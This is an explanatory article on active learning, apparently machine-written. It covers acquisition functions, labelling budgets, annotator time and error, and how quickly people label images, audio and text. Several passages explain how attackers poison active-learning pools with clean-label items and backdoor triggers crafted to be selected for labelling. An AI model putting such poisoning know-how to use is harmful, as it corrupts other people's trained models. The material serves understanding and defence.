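# Human annotation in active learning: a limit on labelling and a target for attack

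## How active learning works and what it asks of the person who labels

In active learning, a machine-learning model selects the items it will learn from next, and a person or some other source then labels them. A label is the right answer for one item, such as "spam" for an email or "horse" for a photograph. In ordinary supervised learning, somebody labels the whole training set first and the model learns from all of it. Active learning suits the common case where unlabelled items cost almost nothing but labels are expensive. The developer has a large collection of unlabelled items, called the pool, and a limit on how much labelling can be done, called the labelling budget. The aim is to train the most accurate model possible within that budget.

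Researchers call the source of the labels the oracle. The oracle is usually a person, called an annotator, and the budget pays for that person's time. It can also be a machine. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes a laboratory robot that ran growth experiments on yeast, where the label was whether the yeast thrived.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a developer wants to sort 10,000 photographs into cats, dogs and horses. An annotator labels 50 of them, picked at random, and the developer trains a first model on those 50. The model is poor, but it can predict three probabilities for each of the other 9,950 photographs, one for each animal, which add up to one. A rule called the acquisition function turns each prediction into a score. The system ranks the unlabelled photographs by score and sends the top one, or the top hundred, to the annotator.

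The annotator chooses a label for each photograph. The system moves the labelled photographs from the pool to the training set, and the developer retrains the model. The model's predictions change, and so do the scores, so the next round selects different photographs. The loop stops when the budget runs out or when more labels no longer improve the model.

The procedure is still in use after several generations of models. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with large language models, describes the same loop in five steps (initialise, query, annotate, train, terminate). But a language model may now select the items, label them, or both.

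The annotator sees only the items that the system selects, in the order it selects them, and returns only a label. In the basic loop, as Settles describes it, the system adds the newly labelled example directly to the training set and then proceeds as in ordinary supervised learning.

### Choosing from a pool, filtering a stream, inventing items

The photograph example is pool-based, meaning the system scores a whole collection before it selects anything. When items arrive one at a time, as on a small device with little memory, the system can filter a stream instead. It scores each item on arrival and either sends it to the annotator or discards it. It often decides by comparing the score with a fixed threshold.

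In membership query synthesis, the system generates new inputs, choosing those whose labels would be most useful, and asks the oracle to label them. In theory this is the most powerful of the settings, but it worked badly with human oracles in a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum, which Settles recounts. People were asked to label handwritten characters that a neural network's training procedure had synthesised. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable character, so there was no right answer to give. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) repeats the warning for oracles made up solely of humans. The method has returned because language models can write new examples that people can read.

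Pools and streams avoid the problem by using real items. If every photograph comes from the setting where the model will be used, every question to the annotator will at least be sensible. That guarantee depends on nobody having tampered with the collection, which the theory assumes. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, define the pool as a set of items sampled independently from the distribution on which they later measure the model's error.

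### Scoring the pool

The simplest and most widely used acquisition functions use uncertainty sampling, which selects the items for which the current model's predictions are least certain. There are three common measures of this uncertainty. In the notation used here, p₁ is the probability of the class the model ranks first, p₂ is the probability of the class it ranks second, and pₖ is the probability of class k.

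Least confidence = 1 − p₁ (select the largest)

Margin = p₁ − p₂ (select the smallest)

Entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over all classes (select the largest)

Least confidence uses only the highest class probability, margin uses the difference between the two highest, and entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. For three classes, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

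Suppose a model classifies two photographs from the pool as cat, dog or horse. It gives the first photograph probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), so the entropy is 0.90 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.39 nats. It gives the second (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), so the entropy is 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347, or about 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10. The margins between the two highest probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05. The least-confidence, margin and entropy rules would all send the second photograph to the annotator rather than the first.

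They do not always agree. A third photograph, on which the model has all but ruled out a horse and cannot separate cat from dog, shows how they come apart:

| Prediction | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Margin sampling now selects the third photograph, while the other two rules still select the second. Settles suggests that margin sampling suits developers who want fewer wrong classifications and that entropy suits those who want accurate probabilities, but the comparisons he reviews gave mixed results. With only two classes, the choice of rule makes no difference, because all three select the item whose probability is nearest to 0.5.

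These formulas are old but still in use. *TypiCore* (2026), a paper on time-series data, presents all three, and *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) includes least confidence and maximum entropy among its candidate strategies.

It also includes several strategies that select for diversity, partly because a system that takes the hundred most uncertain items at once may get near-copies of the same difficult photograph. CoreSet picks the items farthest from anything already labelled, while TypiClust groups the pool into clusters and takes typical items from them. BADGE combines uncertainty and diversity by using the change each item would make to the model's last layer to sample a varied set.

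An uncertainty score describes the model's prediction, and a high one can have several causes. The photograph may show a dog that looks like a cat, or it may be a blur, a picture of a tractor, or an image that a stranger has altered so that it scores highly. Settles gives an example that involves no tampering, in which a point lies exactly on the model's dividing line and far from all the other data. Uncertainty sampling selects it first, but its label gives the model almost no information about the rest of the pool. One remedy is to multiply each item's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, which ranks such outliers lower.

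### Why selection saves labels

In the standard demonstration of active learning, every item is a point between 0 and 1. Points above an unknown threshold have the label 1, and the rest have the label 0. The task is to find the threshold to within 0.001.

Bisection locates the threshold to within 0.001 in about 10 labels. If the threshold is 0.637, the system first queries 0.5 and the oracle answers 0, so the threshold lies in the upper half. It then queries 0.75 (answer 1), 0.625 (answer 0) and 0.6875 (answer 1). These four labels narrow the threshold to an interval one sixteenth of the line long. Each further label halves the interval, and after ten it is 1/1,024 long, just under 0.001.

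With random sampling, a point falls within a given stretch of length 0.001 once in a thousand draws on average, so the developer needs about 1,000 labels before one is likely to land that close to the threshold. Most of the other labels could have been inferred from earlier ones. For an error of ε, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/ε with random sampling and to log(1/ε) with bisection. Reducing the error from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes four more labels with bisection and about 9,000 more with random sampling.

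The method also works with a pool. The developer collects about a thousand unlabelled points, which cost nothing, and sorts them. Their hidden labels form a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and a binary search finds where they change. The developer can then fill in the remaining labels without asking anyone.

Bisection needs few labels because each answer counts for many items, but this also means that one wrong answer can do a lot of damage. If the annotator wrongly answers 1 to the first question, the search discards the half of the line that contains the threshold. Even if the next nine answers are correct, the search ends just below 0.5, almost 0.14 away from the threshold. A single wrong label among a thousand randomly chosen items would do far less harm, because it would conflict with the labels of nearby items.

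The huge saving does not carry over to most problems either. Wang and Dughmi show that selection from a pool can lose its advantage altogether when the data are points on a plane and a straight line divides the classes. They place n points along a convex curve, so that a straight line can separate any one point from the others. If only one point is positive, the system learns very little about the rest from a "no" for one point, and in the worst case the number of questions grows in proportion to n. A system that can invent points avoids this problem by asking about places off the curve, and the number of questions again grows only logarithmically.

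Ordinary data fall somewhere between these extremes. Settles gives a toy example with 400 points in two overlapping clusters, where a classifier reached 70% accuracy from 30 random labels and 90% from 30 labels chosen by uncertainty. On the real task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts in an archive of online discussions, 30 labels gave 73% accuracy when chosen at random and 81% when chosen by uncertainty. He also records cases in which active learning needed more labels than random selection did, and acknowledges that publication bias may partly explain why most published results are favourable. Active learning usually helps, but a developer cannot predict from the theory how much.

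### What the standard account assumes of the oracle

All of this depends on an idealised oracle. The first assumption is that its answers are correct. In the formal set-up of *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), for instance, the learner can request the true label of any item in the pool.

The oracle also always answers, whereas real annotators sometimes decline. In a 2016 theoretical analysis, Zhu and co-authors modelled people who abstain on difficult items until they have seen enough to make up their minds. Active learning still worked under that model, but less efficiently, by an amount that depended on when people became able to decide.

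Settles notes that researchers have often made a third assumption, that labels are either free or equally expensive, so counting labels is enough to measure cost. In practice, one item can take far longer to label than another.

Finally, the formal model assumes that the oracle labels each item without considering where it came from. Authors seldom state this assumption because they already assume that every item in the pool is a fair draw from the real distribution, which makes its origin irrelevant. An annotator in this model can label a photograph "horse" but cannot report that it looks odd, or that forty others like it arrived on the same day. In practice, developers often fill their pools with whatever data they can find. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) starts from the observation that systems which combine active learning with a ready-made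 feature extractor typically use data found in untrusted sources.

Real annotators make mistakes, hesitate and take time over hard items, so the supply of correct labels limits how quickly and cheaply the model can learn. They also label whatever the system selects without checking who added it. Anyone who can add items to the pool can therefore compete for their labels and get items into the training set, even when the annotators are honest.

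### The vocabulary of attack

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies it by purpose in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. Other poisoning changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker cares about, without changing its overall accuracy.

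Wrong labels, whether accidental or deliberate, are called label noise. In the simplest form of poisoning, the attacker submits examples with false labels. An attacker who targets a pool of unlabelled items can add crafted items to it, but usually cannot choose their labels, because the annotator does that. If every crafted item receives the label an honest annotator would give it, the attack is called a clean-label attack. NIST considers this the more realistic threat where the attacker does not control labelling, and notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

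A backdoor is learned behaviour that stays dormant until a hidden pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In an early example from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The resulting classifier assigned that class to any image with the patch. The attacker therefore has to act twice, first altering the training data and later adding the trigger to an input. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen answer.

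A crafted item has no effect on an active learner while it sits unlabelled in the pool, so it must score well enough for the system to select it and then do harm once labelled. Ordinary poisoning does not have to meet the first condition. Müller and Böttinger point out that needing one item to meet both makes an active learner harder to attack in principle.

How hard it is to craft an item that the system will select for labelling depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute a crafted item's score exactly. A grey-box attacker sees only the model's confidence scores, which are enough to work out entropy or margin for any item the attacker can submit. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. NIST defines the last two terms more broadly. Its black-box attacker may also see confidence scores, and its grey-box attacker may have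 any partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture without its parameters. Müller and Böttinger assume an attacker who is grey-box only in NIST's sense. This attacker knows which public network turns each image or sound into a list of features, but has no access to the classifier trained on those features and does not know which acquisition function the system uses.

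## Labelling time, cost and error as the limit on active learning

Papers on active learning usually measure cost by counting labels. If a method reaches its target accuracy with 300 labels and random selection needs 500, the paper reports a saving of 40%. But developers pay for annotators' time, and an acquisition function that selects uncertain items often picks ones that people also find hard. Suppose a random item takes 30 seconds to label and a selected item takes 50. The 500 random labels and the 300 selected labels both take 4 hours and 10 minutes, so the method saves no time. If the annotator also makes more mistakes on the selected items, the developer gets less accurate labels for the same money.

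### How long a label takes

Labelling times vary widely between tasks. Settles reports that transcribing one minute of speech takes about ten minutes at the level of words and nearly seven hours at the level of individual sounds. He also cites his 2008 study with Craven and Friedland, which found that marking the names and relationships in even a simple news story can take half an hour or more. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical text usually requires a biologist with a PhD, which also makes each minute of labelling more expensive.

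Labelling times also vary within a single task. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into events and mark each event as normal or abnormal. Volunteers took about an hour on average to label ten videos, but most videos were fairly quick and a few took much longer.

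One response is to divide each item's score by the time it will probably take to label. Of the photographs in the earlier table, the one with an entropy of 1.08 ranks above the one with 0.74. If the first would take 90 seconds to label and the second 20, the order reverses, because the second has about three times as much entropy per second. But the developer needs the time before anyone has labelled the item, and has to guess it from something visible, such as the length of a sentence.

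In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) used a user study to model how long annotators take to tag the words in a sentence with their parts of speech. By that model, active learning reached 96.5% accuracy in 77% fewer hours than random selection. Active learning can therefore save time as well as labels, although these hours were estimated. The researchers also found that the best selection method depended on how they measured cost, so a developer who compares methods by label count may choose the wrong one.

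The price of chemicals posed a similar problem for the yeast robot described earlier. Always running the cheapest experiment can cost more overall if the results add little information. Settles reports that the robot's active method cut the cost of materials to a third of what that strategy would have required, and to a hundredth of the cost of random experiments.

### Choosing the annotator as well as the item

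The standard account assumes a single oracle, but most projects can draw on several people who differ in price and skill. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to the loop in which the system picks the annotator. Donmez and Carbonell introduced an early version of this idea in 2008, called proactive learning, for oracles that may be wrong, may decline to answer or may charge different fees. The system scores every pair of item and annotator and selects the best one. A simple score multiplies the value of the item's label by the chance of a usable answer, then divides by the fee.

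Suppose a crowd worker charges 1 unit per item and a specialist charges 5. The pool contains a hard item whose label is worth 1.0 to the model and an easy one whose label is worth 0.3.

| Pairing | Value | Chance of a usable answer | Fee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item, crowd worker | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hard item, specialist | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Easy item, crowd worker | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.27 |
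| Easy item, specialist | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.06 |

Uncertainty sampling would send the hard item first. The paired score sends the easy item to the crowd worker first, then the hard item to the specialist. To use this rule, the developer must estimate the chances in the third column, for instance by testing the crowd worker on a sample of typical items beforehand. The estimate matters most for annotators who guess, because their wrong answers go into the training set, whereas a refusal wastes only a fee.

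Some projects cannot buy more expert time at any realistic price. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) deals with such a case. The antivirus company McAfee was receiving more than 300,000 malicious files a day, far more than its analysts could open. The study's detector learned mainly from the noisy verdicts of antivirus scanners, and a simulated expert reviewed a small daily quota of files. With 0.5% of harmless files wrongly flagged, the detector caught 72% of malware without reviews, 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80. The first ten daily reviews added about half a percentage point each on average, and the next seventy added about a sixth of a point each.

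These gains are large for so few labels, but they depend on how good the reviewers are. The study simulated the labels and modelled reviewers' mistakes as random noise. Real analysts would probably make most of their mistakes on files built to look harmless, which are the files that most need an expert.

### Waiting for the next round

The loop also takes time when nobody is labelling, because the system has to retrain the model and rescore the pool between batches. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 labels take a little over eight hours of work. If each round of retraining and rescoring takes ten minutes, updating after every label adds about a week of waiting, compared with an hour and 40 minutes for batches of 100.

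Large batches also have a drawback, since the system picks the hundredth item without having learned anything from the other ninety-nine. Experiments with big pools still use very large batches. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, a study of questions about photographs, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) selected a tenth of the pool at a time, or 90,000 questions per round for their largest dataset.

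In some fields the correct label does not exist yet when the system needs it. New malware can go unrecognised at first, and scanners' verdicts change as their makers learn more. In the malware study, the measured detection rate rose from 72% to 91% when the labels did not follow the order of events, although the detector had not improved. A simulated oracle that gives the final label immediately can overstate an active learner's performance in the same way.

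### Questions that people cannot answer

More time does not help if the question has no good answer. The best-known example is Kevin Lang and Eric Baum's 1992 handwriting experiment. They had first tried a query-generating learner with a program as the oracle.

Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* extends the bisection search from the threshold example to many dimensions. The learner bisects the line between a positive and a negative example to find a point where the right answer changes. It then finds more boundary points nearby until it has enough to solve for the position of the whole dividing plane. The oracle was another neural network, which could answer for any point. The learner copied networks with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units to 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. Ordinary training on functions of that size had run for 150 hours and still fitted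 only 90% of its training data.

In the experiment with people, the examples were images of two handwritten digits, such as a 5 and a 7, and the points between them were blends. According to *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015), which quotes the 1992 paper, Baum and Lang let each person scan through the blends with a mouse and click on the image that seemed to lie at the edge of recognisability. They expected people to make mistakes if the blends flashed up one after another for them to name. The usual account, which Settles follows, differs in saying that people had to label the blends.

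The query learner still performed poorly. Three standard algorithms that learned from additional real digits all beat it. So did a baseline that used no human answers and drew the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the same midpoint did worse than the query learner. Baum and Lang concluded that the question was beyond human competence.

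Bary thinks that later researchers read too much into this. She argues that finding the exact point where a 5 stops being a 5 is an unnatural task, and that other kinds of query would suit people better. The query learner also got no extra real examples, while its three main rivals did. Awasthi and co-authors proposed in 2012 that each query should stay close to a real example, and Bary studies the strictest version, in which the two differ in only one feature. In her test on tweet sentiment, asking annotators for somewhat more than a label gave better results from fewer examples. Her objections weaken the general case against generated queries, but she accepts that people's answers to the digit question were noisy.

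Pool-based selection avoids blends, but uncertainty sampling still selects items close to the boundary between classes. With real digits, these will include the most carelessly written examples. People can usually give some answer, but they will answer more slowly and less reliably than they would for a typical item.

### Pools that waste the budget without an attacker

A model sometimes learns nothing from an annotator's correct answer. Karamcheti and colleagues found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Across eight selection methods, five models and four datasets, active learning generally did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. Larger starting sets helped a little but did not change the outcome.

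To find the cause, they trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. For 25–30% of the questions in a typical dataset, confidence stayed low throughout training. They call these questions collective outliers, meaning groups of items that resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data. Some required the model to read words in the picture. Others depended on outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a blanket, or had several right answers, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held many things. All 100 hard questions drawn at random from two of the datasets belonged to such groups, and labelling errors were too rare to explain the pattern.

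Uncertainty sampling favoured these questions because the model was unsure of the answers, and diversity methods favoured them because they looked unlike anything already labelled. Labelling an ordinary item makes the model more certain about similar items, which lowers their selection scores. Labelling one of these questions taught the model nothing, so the others kept their high scores and went to the annotator in the following rounds. The methods moved on to easier questions only when the impossible ones began to run out.

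When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. The gain was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller again when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the outliers had made active learning less efficient, but removing them is not a remedy, because the researchers needed labels for the whole pool to know what to remove. They took those labels from existing datasets, so the experiment shows that labels were wasted but does not measure how many hours of labelling that would represent.

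The models date from 2021 or earlier. Current ones read text in photographs well, so the impossible questions in a new pool would be different, but the mechanism does not depend on which questions are impossible. Weighting each score by an item's similarity to the rest of the pool, the remedy described earlier for lone outliers, is a weak defence here because items in a group that makes up a quarter of the pool have many neighbours.

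### What noise does to the saving

In the threshold example, one wrong answer sent the bisection search into the wrong half of the line. A system can guard against this by gathering several answers about the same region before it rules anything out, and learning theory describes how many extra labels this takes. Let ν be the lowest error rate that any model of the chosen type can reach. This error comes from mistakes in the labels and from patterns that this type of model cannot represent. Let ε be the extra error that the developer will tolerate, so the target is an error rate of at most ν + ε.

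Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that, for some data distributions, every active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened the result:

Labels needed by active learning, worst case: at least of order dν²/ε²

Labels needed by random sampling, same case: of order dν/ε²

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. The theorem holds when ν lies between 2ε and 1/4, and it applies to any learner that succeeds at least half the time. Dividing the second expression by the first shows that selection can cut the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ν in these cases, but no more.

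The figures below are for ε = 0.01 and leave out d and the constants. They can be compared with one another but do not predict actual numbers of labels.

| Best achievable error ν | Active learning, ν²/ε² | Random sampling, ν/ε² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 500 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 2,000 | 5 |

Raising ν from 5% to 20% multiplies the number of random labels needed by 4 and the number of selected labels needed by 16. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed with either method, whereas bisection with a perfect oracle would need just one more label.

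The proof uses a distribution designed to be hard to learn. Most of the data sit at a single point whose label is obvious. The rest are spread over a few rare points where the labels are nearly random, and the learner has to find the more likely label at each. An active learner reduces the number of labels it needs only by ignoring the obvious point. At the rare points it can only collect repeated labels. For ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the labels at a rare point split 64 to 36, so the more likely one soon becomes clear. For ν = 0.2 they split about 55 to 45, and the learner needs many more.

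These are worst cases, and real data may require fewer labels. Algorithms can come close to the bound. The survey *Active Learning: Problem Settings and Recent Developments*, cited here as *Active Learning* (2020), attributes an upper bound of order θν²/ε² to Dasgupta and co-authors. The disagreement coefficient θ is small when the models still under consideration make different predictions for only a small part of the data.

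Beygelzimer and colleagues also describe an algorithm that copes with noise. It requests each label with a probability p, which is high when the remaining candidate models disagree about the item, and gives each labelled item a weight of 1/p. An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts ten times if selected, which makes up for similar items that were skipped. Many earlier algorithms could miss the best model on noisy data however many labels they received, but this one eventually finds it, provided that no item's probability falls too close to zero.

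On handwritten 3s and 5s, the algorithm matched ordinary training with less than a third of the labels. A simpler variant used between 40% and 82% of the labels on five other standard datasets, with error rates mostly close to those of ordinary training. The dataset that needed 82% also had the highest error, about 29%, as the theory suggests. But a letter-recognition dataset with an error of about 13% needed 75%, so noise explains only part of the difference.

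### When annotators disagree

The theory counts every label that differs from the best model's prediction as an error, but Gruber and colleagues argue that some of these differences carry information. People may disagree about whether a comment is hateful because one misread it, or because reasonable people have different views of what counts as hateful. The second kind of difference is called human label variation. Researchers have found differing labels even in tasks that seem objective, such as identifying parts of speech.

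Uncertainty sampling handles items on which annotators disagree badly. Suppose that 60% of people would call a comment hateful, and the model correctly predicts (0.6, 0.4). The entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, so the system keeps sending similar comments to annotators even though the model has nothing left to learn about them. Baumler and co-authors (2023), whose work Gruber and colleagues review, suggest aligning the model's uncertainty with that of the annotators. The system would then prioritise items where the model's uncertainty is high but people agree, or where its uncertainty is low but people disagree.

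To know how far people agree, the developer has to pay for several labels on the same item. Extra labels can also reduce plain mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong one time in five, independently, their majority vote is wrong about one time in ten, at three times the cost. If the same feature misleads all three, the vote is no more accurate than a single label. On contested items, a majority vote also discards the minority's view. The developer can keep that view by using the proportion of votes as the label, so that the comment above gets 0.6 instead of "hateful". Gruber and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which image classifiers trained on such proportions handled unfamiliar data better.

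Having five people label one comment costs as much as getting one label for each of five comments, and researchers are still working out which is the better use of the budget. It is also hard to tell variation between annotators from error once the labels are collected. In one approach that Gruber and colleagues describe, annotators explain their labels, and people then judge in a second round whether each label is valid. This yields better evidence than labels alone, but it uses more of the budget.

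### Labels suggested by a machine

Many labelling tools reduce the work by showing the annotator a machine's suggestion to accept or correct, which is called pre-annotation. The time saved depends on how often the suggestions are right. Suppose that labelling an item from scratch takes 60 seconds, checking a suggestion takes 15, and correcting a bad one takes another 50. If 90% of the suggestions are right, the average item takes 20 seconds. If 30% are right, it takes 50 seconds, and at 10% it takes 60 seconds, the same as labelling from scratch.

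Gutiérrez and colleagues measured how much time suggested segments save when people label video. Each volunteer labelled five videos with suggestions and five without, and half of them began with the suggestions so that practice would not favour either condition. Suggestions cut labelling time by 35% for 13 of the 18 volunteers. This is a useful gain, but it comes from a small group in a single session.

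Annotators risk drifting towards the machine's answers. Gutiérrez and colleagues call this semantic drift, and point out that it can make labels less valid while annotators appear to agree more. Two people who start from the same mistaken suggestion will agree if neither corrects it.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, looked for this bias in marking the grammatical structure of Czech sentences, a task that requires training. Four annotators worked on eight texts. For each text, one pair corrected a parser's suggestions and the other pair started from scratch. On the strictest measure, the parser alone was right for about 91% of words in text of this kind. Annotators who corrected its output reached 94.5%, and those who started from scratch reached 94.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers concluded that suggestions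 made the work faster and more consistent without lowering its quality.

That is reassuring for trained annotators with an accurate parser and ordinary text, but active learning changes the last two conditions. If the suggestions come from the model in training, uncertainty sampling selects the items on which they are least reliable, and early on the model is poor on everything else too. The annotator then has to correct more suggestions, on harder items, so the suggestions save less time. If the annotator accepts a wrong suggestion, the model's mistake enters its training data as a human label.

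## Why people label images and sounds quickly and raw numbers slowly

How long a label takes, and how likely it is to be wrong, also depend on the form of the data. Müller and Böttinger ran their experiments on photographs and spoken commands because, they wrote, people are very good at annotating images and audio but rather inefficient at processing purely numerical data. They cited no evidence for this. If they are right, human annotators are much better suited to pools of images and audio than to pools of numbers, and images and audio are what Müller and Böttinger attacked, by making small alterations to them.

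A photograph is also a set of numbers, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The smallest pictures in the experiments were 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Nobody could tell a ship from a dog by reading those numbers in a table, but when a screen shows them as coloured squares, most people can name the object in a second or two. So the remark is about whether a display lets people recognise something or makes them work it out.

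### Naming what is in a photograph

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, measured how fast people can recognise what a photograph shows. They flashed photographs that were new to the participants, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, electrical activity recorded from the scalp began to differ between photographs with an animal and photographs without one. The brain had therefore done the visual processing by then, although participants took longer to respond by hand.

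Fabre-Thorpe (2011), in *The characteristics and limits of rapid visual categorization*, reviews the experiments that followed. People answer about 94% correctly, and their fastest reliable responses come 250 to 290 milliseconds after the picture appears. They are just as fast with vehicles as with animals, so an inborn sensitivity to animals does not explain the result. Three weeks of daily practice on the same photographs helped with the difficult ones but did not speed up the fastest responses, so annotators evidently have most of this skill before they start.

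"Animal or not" is a coarse distinction, though. Fabre-Thorpe reports that people need extra processing time to tell a dog from other animals, and most labelling projects require categories at least that fine.

Paid labelling is also much slower than recognition. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016), crowd workers working at their own pace took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question about an image. The researchers attributed much of this time to caution, since platforms may refuse to pay for work with errors. They told workers that mistakes were expected and showed each one a stream of 100 images, each for a tenth of a second. Workers pressed the space bar when they saw a particular thing, such as a dog.

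At that speed, workers press the key after the image has gone. In a calibration test with coloured dots, they reacted 378 milliseconds after the image on average, by which time almost four more images had gone past. To work out which image a worker meant, the researchers showed the same images to five workers, each in a different random order. Their software treated every key press as evidence for the images shown about 400 milliseconds earlier. Because different images precede the dog in each worker's stream, only the dog keeps appearing shortly before a key press.

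The table compares this method with self-paced work by three people per item. Precision is the share of items marked "yes" that were truly "yes", and recall is the share of true "yes" items that the workers found. Each pair of figures gives the self-paced result first.

| Question | Seconds per item, self-paced | Seconds per item, stream | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
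| Is a person riding a motorcycle? | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.83 |
| Are people eating breakfast? | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.74 |
| Is this tweet positive? | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.84 |
| Do these words mean the same? | 6.23 | 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.86 |
| Is this article about housing? | 14.33 | 2.00 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.81 |

For images, the faster method used five workers at 0.1 seconds each instead of three at 1.7 seconds each, which cut the total time per image from 5.1 seconds to 0.5. Precision stayed the same, but recall fell. With ten workers per image, recall matched that of the slower method, and labelling was still about five times as fast. The last three rows show that text takes longer to label than images at either speed. An article of about 105 words took more than eight times as long as an image, probably because people have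 to read words in order.

The fast stream would be less useful for active learning. At a tenth of a second per image, recall began to drop once more than 35% of the images were positive. Uncertainty sampling on a two-class problem selects items with probabilities near 0.5, so about half of them will be positive if the model's probabilities are accurate. Workers also tended to miss atypical examples, which made up 72% of the positive images they overlooked, and uncertainty sampling is likely to select many of those. Workers also had trouble identifying images that lacked an object. When Krishna and colleagues asked them to react to images without a dog, recall was 0.31, and it rose to 0.90 only when the stream was slowed to half a second per image.

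### Drawing outlines and choosing among many classes

A yes-or-no answer takes one key press. Krishna and colleagues point out that the speed of perception and thought limits such tasks, while the speed of the hands limits writing and transcription. Outlining objects in a picture also depends mostly on hand speed. Suppose an annotator places 30 points around a horse at one point per second. The outline takes half a minute, and at that rate a street scene with 20 vehicles and pedestrians takes ten minutes, even if the annotator recognised everything in it within a few seconds. Combining several people's outlines is also harder than counting their votes. A developer who needs outlines should budget far more than 1.7 seconds an object.

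The number of classes also affects labelling time. Krishna and colleagues sorted 2,000 images into ten categories. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each image for every category meant 20,000 questions and more than 28 hours of work. Their stream took about three and a quarter hours. It started with the most common category and removed the images that workers found before moving to the next.

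### Recordings take time to play

A spoken command is almost as easy to label as a photograph. Müller and Böttinger used ten, including "yes", "left" and "right", and a listener can name such a word as soon as it ends. But listening to a recording takes as long as the recording lasts, unless the annotator speeds up the playback or stops early. Marking or typing takes further time, and transcription adds a great deal more, as the figures from Settles given earlier show.

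The best measurements of how long it takes to mark events in a recording come from video. In *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection*, Yoshida, Shibata and colleagues (2024) had eight workers label three collections of videos in several ways. The figures below are minutes of work per minute of video.

| What the annotator provides | BEOID | GTEA | THUMOS '14 |
|---|---|---|---|
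| The actions that occur anywhere in the video | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| One moment within every action | 2.44 | 3.03 | 1.10 |
| The start and end of every action | 3.72 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| The action in one frame every 3 seconds | 2.09 | 1.98 | 1.31 |
| The action in one frame every 30 seconds | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Marking the start and end of every action in an hour of GTEA video would take about four and a half hours. An hour of THUMOS '14 video would take less than half as long, mainly because it has far fewer actions per minute. Video can also be labelled in less time than it takes to play. In the first row, annotators named the actions in a THUMOS '14 video in less than half its running time, so they must have skipped parts or sped it up. Skipping is riskier with sound, because a listener cannot tell what is going on from a single moment.

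In the last two rows, software picks the frames and the annotator only names the action in each, so the task is again labelling pictures. Going from two frames a minute to twenty added between 57 and 98 seconds of work per minute of video, or roughly three to five and a half seconds per extra frame. However, actions that fall between the chosen frames get no label.

### Combining numbers in the head

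A row of numbers contains nothing an annotator can recognise, so they have to know what is normal for each column, judge how much each departure matters and then combine those judgements. Psychologists have studied the last step most closely.

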